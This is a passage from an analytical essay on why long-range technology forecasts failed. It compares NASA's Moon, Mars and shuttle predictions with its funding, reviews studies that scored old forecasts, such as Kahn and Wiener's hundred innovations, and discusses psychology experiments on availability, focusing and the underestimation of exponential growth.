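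The next table sets the main forecasts beside NASA's share of federal spending in the year when people made them.

| Made in | NASA's share | Forecaster | Moon landing | Mars landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | – | Levitt | 2000 | 2000 |
| 1957 | – | Look | 1990s | Probably not in a living person's lifetime |
| 1960 | 0.5% | Look | 1967–1969 | – |
| 1960 | 0.5% | Eisenhower's advisers | After 1975 | – |
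| 1964 | 3.5% | RAND panel | – | About 1984–1990 |
| 1965 | 4.3% | Levitt | 1969–1971 | 1976 |
| 1969 | 2.3% | Space Task Group | – | By 1984 |

Forecasts became bolder as funding increased. Early forecasts gave dates that were too late for the goals the government went on to fund, though Levitt's 1957 date for Mars was already too early. Later forecasts were generally too optimistic.

### Did forecasters extend a budget?

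NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 percent in 1966, fell to about 1 percent by 1975 and is now about 0.4 percent. One explanation for the failed forecasts is that people mistook a crash programme for a technological trend. They saw the United States go from its first satellite to a Moon landing in eleven and a half years, and assumed progress would continue at that rate without considering who would keep funding it.

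NASA spent about $67 billion from 1970 to 1984. It would have received about $300 billion if it had kept its 1966 share, or about $180 billion if its budget had only kept up with inflation after 1966. The difference would have paid for a very large Mars programme, although more money would not have guaranteed that engineers could keep a crew alive for a journey of two years or more.

Unlike a general tendency to overrate prominent technologies, this explanation also accounts for the errors of 1957 and 1960, when forecasters assumed ordinary budgets and did not anticipate the spending on Apollo.

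The pattern of extrapolation fits the Space Task Group less well. By September 1969 NASA's share of the federal budget had been falling for three years, and the political signs were poor. Stafford describes a newspaper report from the day after Apollo 11 took off, in which Senator Mike Mansfield argued that problems on Earth should come before the space programme once astronauts had reached the Moon. The group hoped that the landing would reverse a decline it already saw. Some expectations also stayed high after funding fell. In 1974, two years after the last Moon landing, Neil Armstrong still predicted underground lunar cities by 2024.

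Not every forecast from the peak years proved too bold. The Air Force's 1963–64 study, Project Forecast, led to laser-guided weapons and the C-5 transport aircraft within about a decade, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Shortcuts to the Future* (1987). An officer in charge of the follow-up study called the original "extremely conservative", though he had an interest in making the new one look achievable. The Air Force paid for much of what Project Forecast recommended, which again suggests that funding determines whether such forecasts look too cautious or too bold.

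Electronics also weakened the case for sending people into space. Von Braun had expected armed forces to watch troop movements from orbiting platforms. The Air Force began to develop a crewed station to do this, but the government cancelled it in June 1969, partly because automatic satellites could do the work. Many forecasts came true without the crew. Gordon and Helmer expected permanent uncrewed research stations on Mars by 2000, and NASA has had working spacecraft on or around the planet continuously since 1997. Forecasters who counted on astronauts underrated the machines that would do the work instead, which is some evidence for the neglect claim.

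### NASA's forecast of 1976

NASA tried to forecast more carefully after the boom. In June 1974 its administrator, James Fletcher, commissioned Outlook for Space, a study that looked ahead to 2000. A team led from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote the technical volume, *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980-2000* (1976).

The team recognised the danger of projecting the technology of its own day. It organised the work around how future systems might acquire, process, transfer and store information, energy and matter. It chose this over established fields such as power and propulsion because those would probably reflect current technology. The resulting grid was broad enough to include automated thinking, mining on the Moon and storing energy as antimatter.

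The team forecast what technology could do, and a separate exercise checked whether it would be ready for particular missions. The forecast therefore didn't assume that funding would continue at Apollo's level. But the absence of lunar mines in 2000 doesn't refute the forecast either, since a mission can be feasible without anyone paying for it.

NASA's forecasts for the space shuttle, its partly reusable spacecraft, are easier to check. In the early 1970s the agency expected up to 60 flights a year at about $10.5 million each. The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and its average cost over the whole programme was about $1.5 billion a flight. Adjusted for inflation, that was roughly 27 times the forecast cost.

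### Which forecasts were wrong only in date?

Launches eventually became cheap and frequent. In today's prices, the shuttle forecast implied about $2,900 per kilogram to orbit. SpaceX charges roughly $4,000 per kilogram for a full load on its Falcon 9 rocket, which reuses its first stage. SpaceX passed 60 launches a year in 2022, about four decades after NASA had hoped to reach that rate. Worldwide, launch attempts fell from about 140 in 1967 to about 55 in 2004, then rose above 300 in 2025.

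NASA was roughly right about what reusable rockets could achieve, but wrong about when they would achieve it and which vehicle would do it. It also misjudged what the rockets would carry. Most Falcon 9 launches now carry satellites for SpaceX's own internet service, and few carry people.

The forecast of a lunar base may also come true late. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and the longest stay on the surface so far is about three days. Artemis II did not land. A presidential order of December 2025 called for an American landing by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. China aims to land people by 2030. An outpost in 2030 would be at least 46 years later than the RAND panel's median estimate.

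The Mars forecasts are harder to excuse as merely early. In 1969 the Space Task Group thought a landing was possible within 15 years. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush set a target of 2019, 29 years away. Both dates have passed without a crew leaving for Mars. A landing in the 2040s would show that the idea was sound, but it would not help the people who used the forecasts of the 1960s to decide what to build in the following twenty years.

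## Studies that scored old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), one of the earliest counts of how often forecasters go wrong, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the subject of the prediction made no difference.

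Wise also compared predictions of change with predictions that things would stay as they were. If forecasters had been too enthusiastic about new technology in general, their predictions of change should have been wrong more often, but he found no significant difference. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Wise was generous in counting predictions still "in process" in 1976 as correct, since some may have stalled later. He sorted the predictions by who made them and what kind of claim they made, not by how prominent each technology was at the time. His overall success rate therefore combines predictions about the prominent technologies of 1900 or 1930 with predictions about all the others.

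### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Researchers have scored *The Year 2000* more often than any other book. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left the RAND Corporation to co-found the Hudson Institute, published it with his colleague Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from a range of scientific fields independently rate Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the five-point scale they used: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 if the judge could not imagine what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast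 passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred did.

| Four best-rated forecasts | Four worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power generation |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
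| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The pass mark was so strict that one dissenting judge could fail a forecast. If seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and it failed. It would have passed only if another judge had found it remarkable enough for a 1, so the score partly measures how impressed the judges were. Some forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also too vague to mark consistently.

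Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. According to Muehlhauser, they may have meant either that 90 to 95 percent of the innovations would happen, or that 90 to 95 percent of them had a high chance of happening, perhaps 65 to 90 percent each. They were overconfident on both readings, but much more so on the first.

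Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than anything on the second, they gave each of the hundred a probability above 83 percent. They were right less than half the time. By comparison, a review of early research on calibration found that untrained people who said they were 90 percent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question were right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

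They did say that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to apply only to their broad scenarios, because they also made many concrete statements that are hard to read as anything but predictions. For instance, they suspected that fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, would be widely built in the 1980s and 1990s, but only a few countries ever ran one.

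Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same hundred innovations were, so the low score does not show that Kahn and Wiener were worse forecasters than their contemporaries.

### Schnaars and the spirit of the 1960s

In *Megamistakes* (1989), Steven Schnaars found that only about 20 percent of the forecasts he examined had succeeded. According to The Christian Science Monitor, his sources included *The Year 2000*, TRW's 1966 Probe exercise, corporate studies, and forecasts from Newsweek, the Wall Street Journal and Business Week. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* reports that an earlier article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson covered a sample of forecasts from the preceding twenty years, of which fewer than one in four had come true.

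Schnaars argued most directly that forecasters project the technology of their own day. He and Berenson blamed many failed forecasts on forecasters who were "enamored" of a technology or swayed by the "spirit of the times," and who neglected basic facts about the market. In *Megamistakes*, he devoted a chapter to the mood of the 1960s and argued that expert opinion was nearly unanimous because experts found it almost impossible to break free from their times.

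His examples fit this explanation only loosely. According to *Back to the future again*, American carmakers spent millions on jet-powered cars in the 1960s, Goodyear tested translucent tyres lit from inside by bulbs, and food companies made soup and biscuits from oil. Forecasters expected households to wash their dishes with ultrasound. Hardly anyone would call ultrasonic dishwashing or food made from oil the defining technology of the decade. These cases suggest that people were too optimistic about new products of every kind, rather than about the era's defining technology in particular.

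The argument from unanimity has a similar weakness. Experts in the 1960s also agreed that computers would become much cheaper and more widespread, and Schnaars accepted that they were right. Forecasters who agreed may have been influenced by a common mood, but we can't tell from their agreement in which direction it misled them.

His failure rate also depends on when he counted. In 1989 the forecasts for 2000 still had eleven years left, and *Back to the future again* objected that some of the ideas he dismissed, including teleshopping and computer-guided cars, looked promising again. Both have since arrived. Videotex, which let people read databases and manage bank accounts from home, failed in the United States in the 1980s, but the World Wide Web later provided the same services. These forecasts were still badly wrong for a company deciding what to sell in 1985.

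### How much depends on the marking

The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by Albright's low score for Kahn and Wiener's list, so he marked the hundred items himself and got a similar result. He judged that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent were close, so a lenient marker could have reported 74 percent. Similarly, The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* were at least partly right.

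The gap between graders can be far wider when forecasters grade themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts by extrapolating exponential growth in computing, gave himself a widely quoted accuracy rate of 86 percent, counting some predictions that came true a year or two late. A strict regrading of a public list of his predictions gave 7 percent. The same strict approach gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. These figures are not comparable with Albright's, because the grader, the standard and the kinds of predictions were all different.

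The most favourable formal study concerns military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76 after Kott and Perconti had settled disagreements.

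Kott and Perconti scored a statement as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. The forecasts did not have to be right about adoption. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. By their most generous measure, 89 percent of the statements were about areas where research had advanced and was still active. The RAND panel's 1964 forecast of controlled fusion power by 1986 would probably pass that test.

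In a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and was able to check 435. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, this meant 1997 to 2003. About 35 percent succeeded, compared with an estimated 21 percent for random guesses.

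Under this rule, a forecast also fails if the event happens too early. For a prediction made in 1967 about 2000, the window runs from about 1990 to 2010. Mullins would therefore have rejected an innovation that appeared in 1985, which a judge on Albright's panel would have accepted. She counted 12 of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* as successes, or 38 percent, although her sample was not simply the list of a hundred innovations.

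*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins also worked on, used the same 30 percent rule. It found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

| Study | When people made the forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
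|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or in process | Under 50% |
| Albright | 1967 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Schnaars | Mostly 1960s to 1980s | The predicted product or market materialised | About 20% |
| Fye and colleagues, beyond ten years | Various | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Mullins | 1964–2000 | Within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
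| Kott and Perconti | 1991–2000 | A working system somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

Albright, Schnaars, Hines and Mullins all used *The Year 2000*, so their agreement that most long-range forecasts fail rests partly on forecasts by the same two people.

### Were the forecasts too early or too late?

Both Mullins and Fye and colleagues concluded that forecasters are as likely to predict an event too late as too early. If they are right, the usual picture of forecasters as over-excited is wrong. But Mullins could calculate a date error only for forecasts that had come true at some point, which excluded 187 of the 423 in her main analysis. She also set aside 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years.

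The effect is clearest for the forecasts she classified as expert opinion, nearly all of which came from the RAND study of 1964. Of 58 forecasts, 19 had come true, typically six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The other 39, two-thirds of the total, had still not come true after half a century, so the experts look cautious only if those forecasts are ignored.

Some technologies may seem to have arrived early only because the forecasts were loosely worded. The RAND experts predicted lightweight rocket weapons for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading forecasts like this one. Even so, the split between early and late arrivals suggests that the experts predicted some technologies too late and others far too early, which an average would hide.

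### Computing forecasts did better

Albright's most important result was that accuracy varied by field across the hundred innovations. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright's summary names eight others: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

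Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in forecasts from the 1990s. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control scored 0.87 on average, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 200 if a statement needed at least half marks to count as valid, and about one time in 30 if it needed more than half.

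Part of that gap comes from the list itself. Weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest score, 0.50. The nine statements in that group included two pairs that could hardly both be right. In one pair, one source predicted that aircraft and ground vehicles would not have laser weapons, while two others predicted a laser that could destroy aircraft from the air. The other pair had a similar contradiction about electromagnetic guns. Whatever happened, these four statements could not average much more than 0.5.

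Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than other forecasts, but could not explain this from their data. Albright thought this was because computers and communications had already shown sustained gains in capability and falling costs by 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to extend.

This advantage has limits, because a forecaster can be right that the era's technology will keep improving and still greatly exaggerate its reach. Many of Kurzweil's failures came from assuming that other things would improve as computers had. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Stine did the same in 1961, when he applied this kind of curve to speed, energy and life expectancy.

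### Recoding the forecasts by salience

None of these studies reports whether forecasts about salient technologies did worse than others. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast: method, time frame, subject area, type of publication, where it came from and which region it concerned. Schnaars wrote about the mood of the times but did not compare fashionable technologies with unfashionable ones. The overrating claim therefore has not been tested on the data that seem best suited to it.

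Someone could recode Kahn and Wiener's list fairly easily. Two or more people who had not seen Albright's results would classify each innovation by whether it was salient in 1967, then compare how often the forecasts in each group were too high.

Contemporary writing provides some of the evidence. In Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the sociologist Daniel Bell complained about the "bewitchment of technology" and the press's appetite for gadgets. Bell chaired the commission for which Kahn and Wiener had prepared their forecasts. He expected great changes from biomedical engineering, computers and, possibly, weather modification. Using his essay and government spending, a rough coding by field might look like this:

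| Field | Evidence of salience in 1967 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communication | Bell expected the computer's impact to be "vast" | About 80% |
| Aerospace | NASA received about 3.5% of federal spending | 50% or less |
| Defence | Vietnam War and nuclear arms race | 50% or less |
| Health and humans | Bell expected longer lives from biomedical engineering | 50% or less |
| The other five | Weaker or mixed | 50% or less |

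If salience simply made forecasters too optimistic, computing should have been among the worst fields, but it was the best. The other rows do not settle whether salience did harm elsewhere, because "50 percent or less" covers a wide range. Suppose that 15 of the hundred forecasts concerned computers and communication, 35 concerned the other salient fields and 50 concerned the rest. These numbers are invented, but both of the following cases fit the results that Albright published:

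| | Forecasts | Accurate in case A | Accurate in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and communication | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Other salient fields | 35 | 14 | 9 |
| Remaining fields | 50 | 19 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45 |

In case A, 40 percent of forecasts in the other salient fields are accurate, compared with 38 percent in the remaining fields, so salience makes almost no difference. In case B, the figures are 26 and 48 percent, which would strongly support the claim for everything except computing. Albright's individual ratings could show which case is correct.

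Coding whole fields would still be too crude, and it would be better to code each innovation separately. Nuclear technology, one of the most prominent of the period, has no field of its own, and satellite broadcasting could belong to either aerospace or communication. Among the eight innovations in the table of best and worst ratings, business computers and the two forecasts about communication were clearly linked to salient technologies and succeeded. Nuclear excavation and missile defence were also salient but failed. Hibernation, which was not a leading technology of the day, failed twice. Eight extreme cases cannot establish a success rate for forecasts about salient technologies, but they include both successes and failures.

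The coders would also have to decide, before seeing the results, whether "salient" means the single most prominent technology or any of several. Otherwise, they could call space the era technology of 1967, move computing into the other group and make the claim look much stronger.

Albright's scale also cannot show when forecasters underrated something. "Pervasive business use of computers" was correct, but it understated what computers were doing by 2000. Bell named computing as one of the main technologies of the future, but he still underestimated its spread. He expected tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, connected to giant central machines, and thought computers would change intellectual life and organisations more than daily life. By 2000, about half of American households owned a computer.

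John Naisbitt looked for trends by analysing newspapers, so he was in effect forecasting from what was prominent. The physicist Gerard O'Neill instead favoured areas he thought other people had underrated. Naisbitt's predictions are too vague to score, but his general picture has held up better than that of most well-known futurists. O'Neill's checkable predictions have mostly failed. Two careers are not much evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that betting against the fashionable technology is safer.

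Testing that claim would require counting how many of Kahn and Wiener's items concern each technology, because accuracy scores do not measure how much attention each one received.

These studies provide even less evidence about neglect, because they begin with predictions people made. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps their most serious limitation, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may suffer as much as one that expects a weapon that never comes. Kahn and Wiener's list did include at least one important technology that most of their contemporaries missed, the two-way pocket phone.

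## Experiments on how people judge salient technologies and trends

Scored collections of old predictions cannot show whether prominence itself distorts a forecast, because prominent technologies differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Psychologists have run experiments with words, cities and diseases that change what people attend to while keeping the facts the same, and the results support parts of the usual explanation. But when people extend steep curves by intuition, their estimates are usually too low.

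### Availability

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman tested this in ten studies with about 1,500 people, mostly students. In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. In other versions of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

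In another study, participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. One group recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another group of 99 judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. By the same process, a forecaster in 1966 who could name a dozen space projects but nothing new in cargo shipping might have concluded that space would matter more than shipping.

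These studies exaggerate how often availability misleads people. Tversky and Kahneman picked their letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first, so for the other consonants the answer that comes easily, first place, is correct. The Association for Psychological Science notes that an earlier research programme, also based on experiments, reached a much more favourable view of human judgment.

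Tversky and Kahneman speculated that people forecast a unique event by how easily they can construct a story leading to it, and that these stories are simple, with one obvious change while everything else stays the same. This fits the 1950s science fiction that had rocketships but only male pilots. But Tversky and Kahneman also quoted a study of flood plains in which managers treated recent floods as the upper limit on future losses. Relying on what comes to mind can make people expect too little, as Levitt did in 1957 when he predicted a Moon landing in 2000.

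### The focusing illusion

In a focusing illusion, people give too much weight to whatever they are attending to. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. They randomly assigned each student to rate either their own life satisfaction or that of a similar student at another university, on a scale from −5 to +5. The table gives California's lead over the Midwest in these ratings, adjusted for demographic differences.

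| | Students' ratings of their own lives | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |

The students' error about life overall was modest, roughly 0.3 standard deviations. They knew that Californians liked their climate more but overrated how much this mattered to life as a whole. Forecasters can make the same mistake when they correctly predict what a technology will do but exaggerate how much else it will change.

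Mentioning a subject may not be enough to cause the illusion. Schkade and Kahneman told half the students that the survey was about climate, and this had no effect on their ratings. In other research they describe, students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second.

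The experiment closest to long-range forecasting is by Loewenstein and Frederick (also cited by Schkade and Kahneman). One group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, and another judged how matching changes had affected them over the past ten. The first group predicted much larger effects than the second reported. But nobody checked the predictions a decade later, and the second group may have misremembered.

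Schkade and Kahneman concluded that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." They added in a footnote that the problem is less severe for things that really are important. A forecaster who wants to correct for the illusion would therefore need to know how important the technology is, which is what they are trying to predict.

### Possibilities described in detail

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description that lists specific possibilities usually seems more likely than a general description of the same event. For instance, people tend to rate "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" as more likely than "death due to an accident".

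Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
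| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should be 100 percent. When only two outcomes were possible, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the average estimates of 149 medical students added up to 99 percent. So the doctors gave too little weight to alternatives that nobody had spelled out, rather than simply inflating whatever the researchers asked about.

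In another test, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a patient with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other half saw a list that named three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second.

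This is the best experimental support for the neglect claim, because a technology that nobody has thought of always belongs under "none of the above". It is weaker support for the claim that forecasters overrate the era technology. Support theory predicts inflated estimates for anything described in detail, including the human hibernation that Kahn and Wiener listed twice in 1967. The era technology would benefit only if forecasters described it more fully or split it into more items than its rivals. The effect also doesn't always appear. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the estimates for separate possibilities sometimes added up to too little.

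### People underestimate exponential growth

In the studies that introduced availability, Tversky and Kahneman found that people underestimate steep curves. Participants had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512, or 2,250 when the numbers ran from 8 down to 1, but the correct answer is 40,320. If a fast-moving technology simply carried people away, they should overestimate such curves.

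The standard experiment on exponential growth is Wagenaar and Sagaria's of 1975, in which people intuitively continued a rising series. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a simple model. If the true series is

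y = e^(bx)

then each step multiplies it by e^b. People behave as if each step multiplied it by

αe^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2.

In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, b is 1. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 at each step and predict about 400.

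People underestimated growth more when they had more data. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers covering the same range. Students who saw seven gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. The researchers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, and extra numbers make those differences smaller.

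Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research, so its percentages deserve less weight than the results of later studies, which mostly agree with it about the direction of the error. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases an epidemic that starts with 974 would reach after 30 days.

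| How the question described growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

The bias toward low answers shrank when the question gave a doubling time, and for slow growth the median answer was slightly too high. This may help forecasters of computing, who often think in doubling times. More than 80 percent of the students expected most other participants to answer too low, so knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it.

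People also underestimated exponential growth during the coronavirus epidemic. Ryan and Evers (2021) found that 77 percent of predictions of case numbers were too low. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their answers underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. In another study in the paper, people who estimated future cases in three-day steps gave final figures 173 percent higher than those of people who made a single guess.

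Lammers and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage may have made people more willing to accept such corrections. This would be an effect of salience, but they did not vary the coverage. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) found a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020, after months of pandemic news, so prominence alone evidently does not make people see a curve as steep.

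The scale of a graph affects how much people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, the underestimates were largest on linear scales. Some predictions were close to correct on logarithmic scales, where the curve becomes a straight line.

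People often damp ordinary trends too, forecasting a smaller rise than the data imply. But Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers found in 2013 that people damped steep trends but exaggerated shallow ones, which suggests they were drawing on experience of how fast things usually change.

### Underrating a curve while overrating a technology

A person can underestimate how much a technology will improve while overestimating its share of the changes in daily life, because these are different quantities. Suppose someone expects a machine to become 100 times faster in 20 years and to account for half of all the changes in daily life over that time. If it becomes 1,000 times faster but accounts for a tenth of the changes, they have made both errors.

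Many professional forecasters avoided the tendency to underestimate exponential growth seen in laboratory experiments, because they plotted trends instead of relying on intuition. Stine plotted speeds on a logarithmic scale and extended the line, as did AGARD's 1977 report. But that tendency is also a crude safeguard against assuming that growth will last, and this method removes it.

Damping a trend counts as a mistake in these experiments because the experimenter decides that growth will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". Most growth outside the laboratory eventually slows, so someone who damps a trend may predict more accurately than someone who calculates its continuation correctly.

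Damping does not guarantee a cautious forecast, though. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm allowed for a considerable slowdown in the growth of nuclear capacity, but the actual slowdown was far greater.

### Funding, news coverage and the choice of experts

Forecasts about a prominent technology could be too high even if no forecaster's judgment were biased. Geels and Smit argue that promises can help a technology advance. Harro van Lente described a cycle in which researchers promise a result, others accept the promise, and it then becomes a requirement for the researchers. On this view, a forecast is partly an attempt to win support, and modest forecasts may fail to win it.

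In 2024 Hao Peng and colleagues reported that grant proposals with more promotional language were up to twice as likely to win funding. But those proposals also tended to be more innovative, so reviewers may have been rewarding the ideas. The researchers also examined the wording of proposals, not the dates or quantities in forecasts. And researchers in obscure fields need money too, so unless more money is at stake in prominent technologies, incentives don't explain why those technologies in particular attract inflated forecasts. More money was at stake in space in 1969, when the Space Task Group's dates for Mars were also a proposal for NASA's budget.

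News coverage can mislead people even when they reason well from what they read. Research on this has concentrated on causes of death. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, a 1978 study, argued that people would overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide, which get disproportionate publicity, and underestimate "quiet killers". A year later, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found that people's estimates were related to newspaper coverage. However, editors may choose stories about dangers that readers already find memorable. Comparing the number of stories about each technology in the 1950s and 1960s with forecasts from the same years would be more relevant here.

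The choice of experts can also shift a forecast without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a group of engineers in 1964 gave estimates for the first Mars landing that were spread evenly from 1980 to 2040, averaging 2010. If only those who expected a landing before 2000 went to work on spaceflight, a panel of spaceflight engineers would give an average of 1990.

Something like this may happen in practice. Gunther Tichy reported in 2004 that in an Austrian Delphi study, the participants who rated their own expertise highest were also the most optimistic. He compared their answers with those of other participants, not with what later happened, so the self-rated experts may have known something the others did not. Wise found that expertise in a subject made no difference to accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt that they did.

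These explanations lead to different predictions. If funding is the cause, experts should give lower forecasts when they answer anonymously and have no money at stake. If selection is the cause, experts from neighbouring fields should give lower forecasts than specialists. If salience is the cause, anyone who follows the news closely should give inflated forecasts, including people with no connection to the field.

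### A design that would vary salience

None of the experiments described here varied how prominent a technology was and then scored long-range forecasts about it. An experimenter could do this without waiting decades by using old technologies in disguise:

1. Choose about 40 technologies with good records, using a rule fixed in advance so that failures are included. Remove their names and dates and rescale the numbers.
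2. Show each participant the performance, cost and adoption of eight of them up to a cut-off year.
3. Pick one of the eight at random for each participant and make it prominent, with news stories and pictures that contain no further evidence about its prospects. Provide equally long reading on an unrelated subject for people in a control group.
4. Ask everyone to forecast performance and adoption 20 years after the cut-off, and to divide 100 points for future importance among the eight technologies and "something else".
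5. Compare the answers with what happened.

The experimenter should tell participants that the technology in the news stories was chosen at random. Otherwise they could reasonably take the coverage as a sign that the technology was important.

The experiment would mainly compare forecasts for the same technology when it was prominent and when it was not. If salience inflates forecasts of performance or adoption, that would support the overrating claim. If it raises only the importance points, people are probably under a focusing illusion. A fall in the points for "something else" would support the neglect claim. A simple comparison would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the California study, about 0.3 standard deviations.

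Scoring importance would be the hardest part, because the experimenter would have to choose a measure before seeing any answers, such as each technology's share of spending 20 years later. An hour of invented news is a weak substitute for living through the Apollo programme, so a null result would not rule out a larger effect in real life. Experimenters could strengthen the test by spreading the stories over several weeks and recruiting professional forecasters as well as students.

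## Technologies whose steep extrapolations came true

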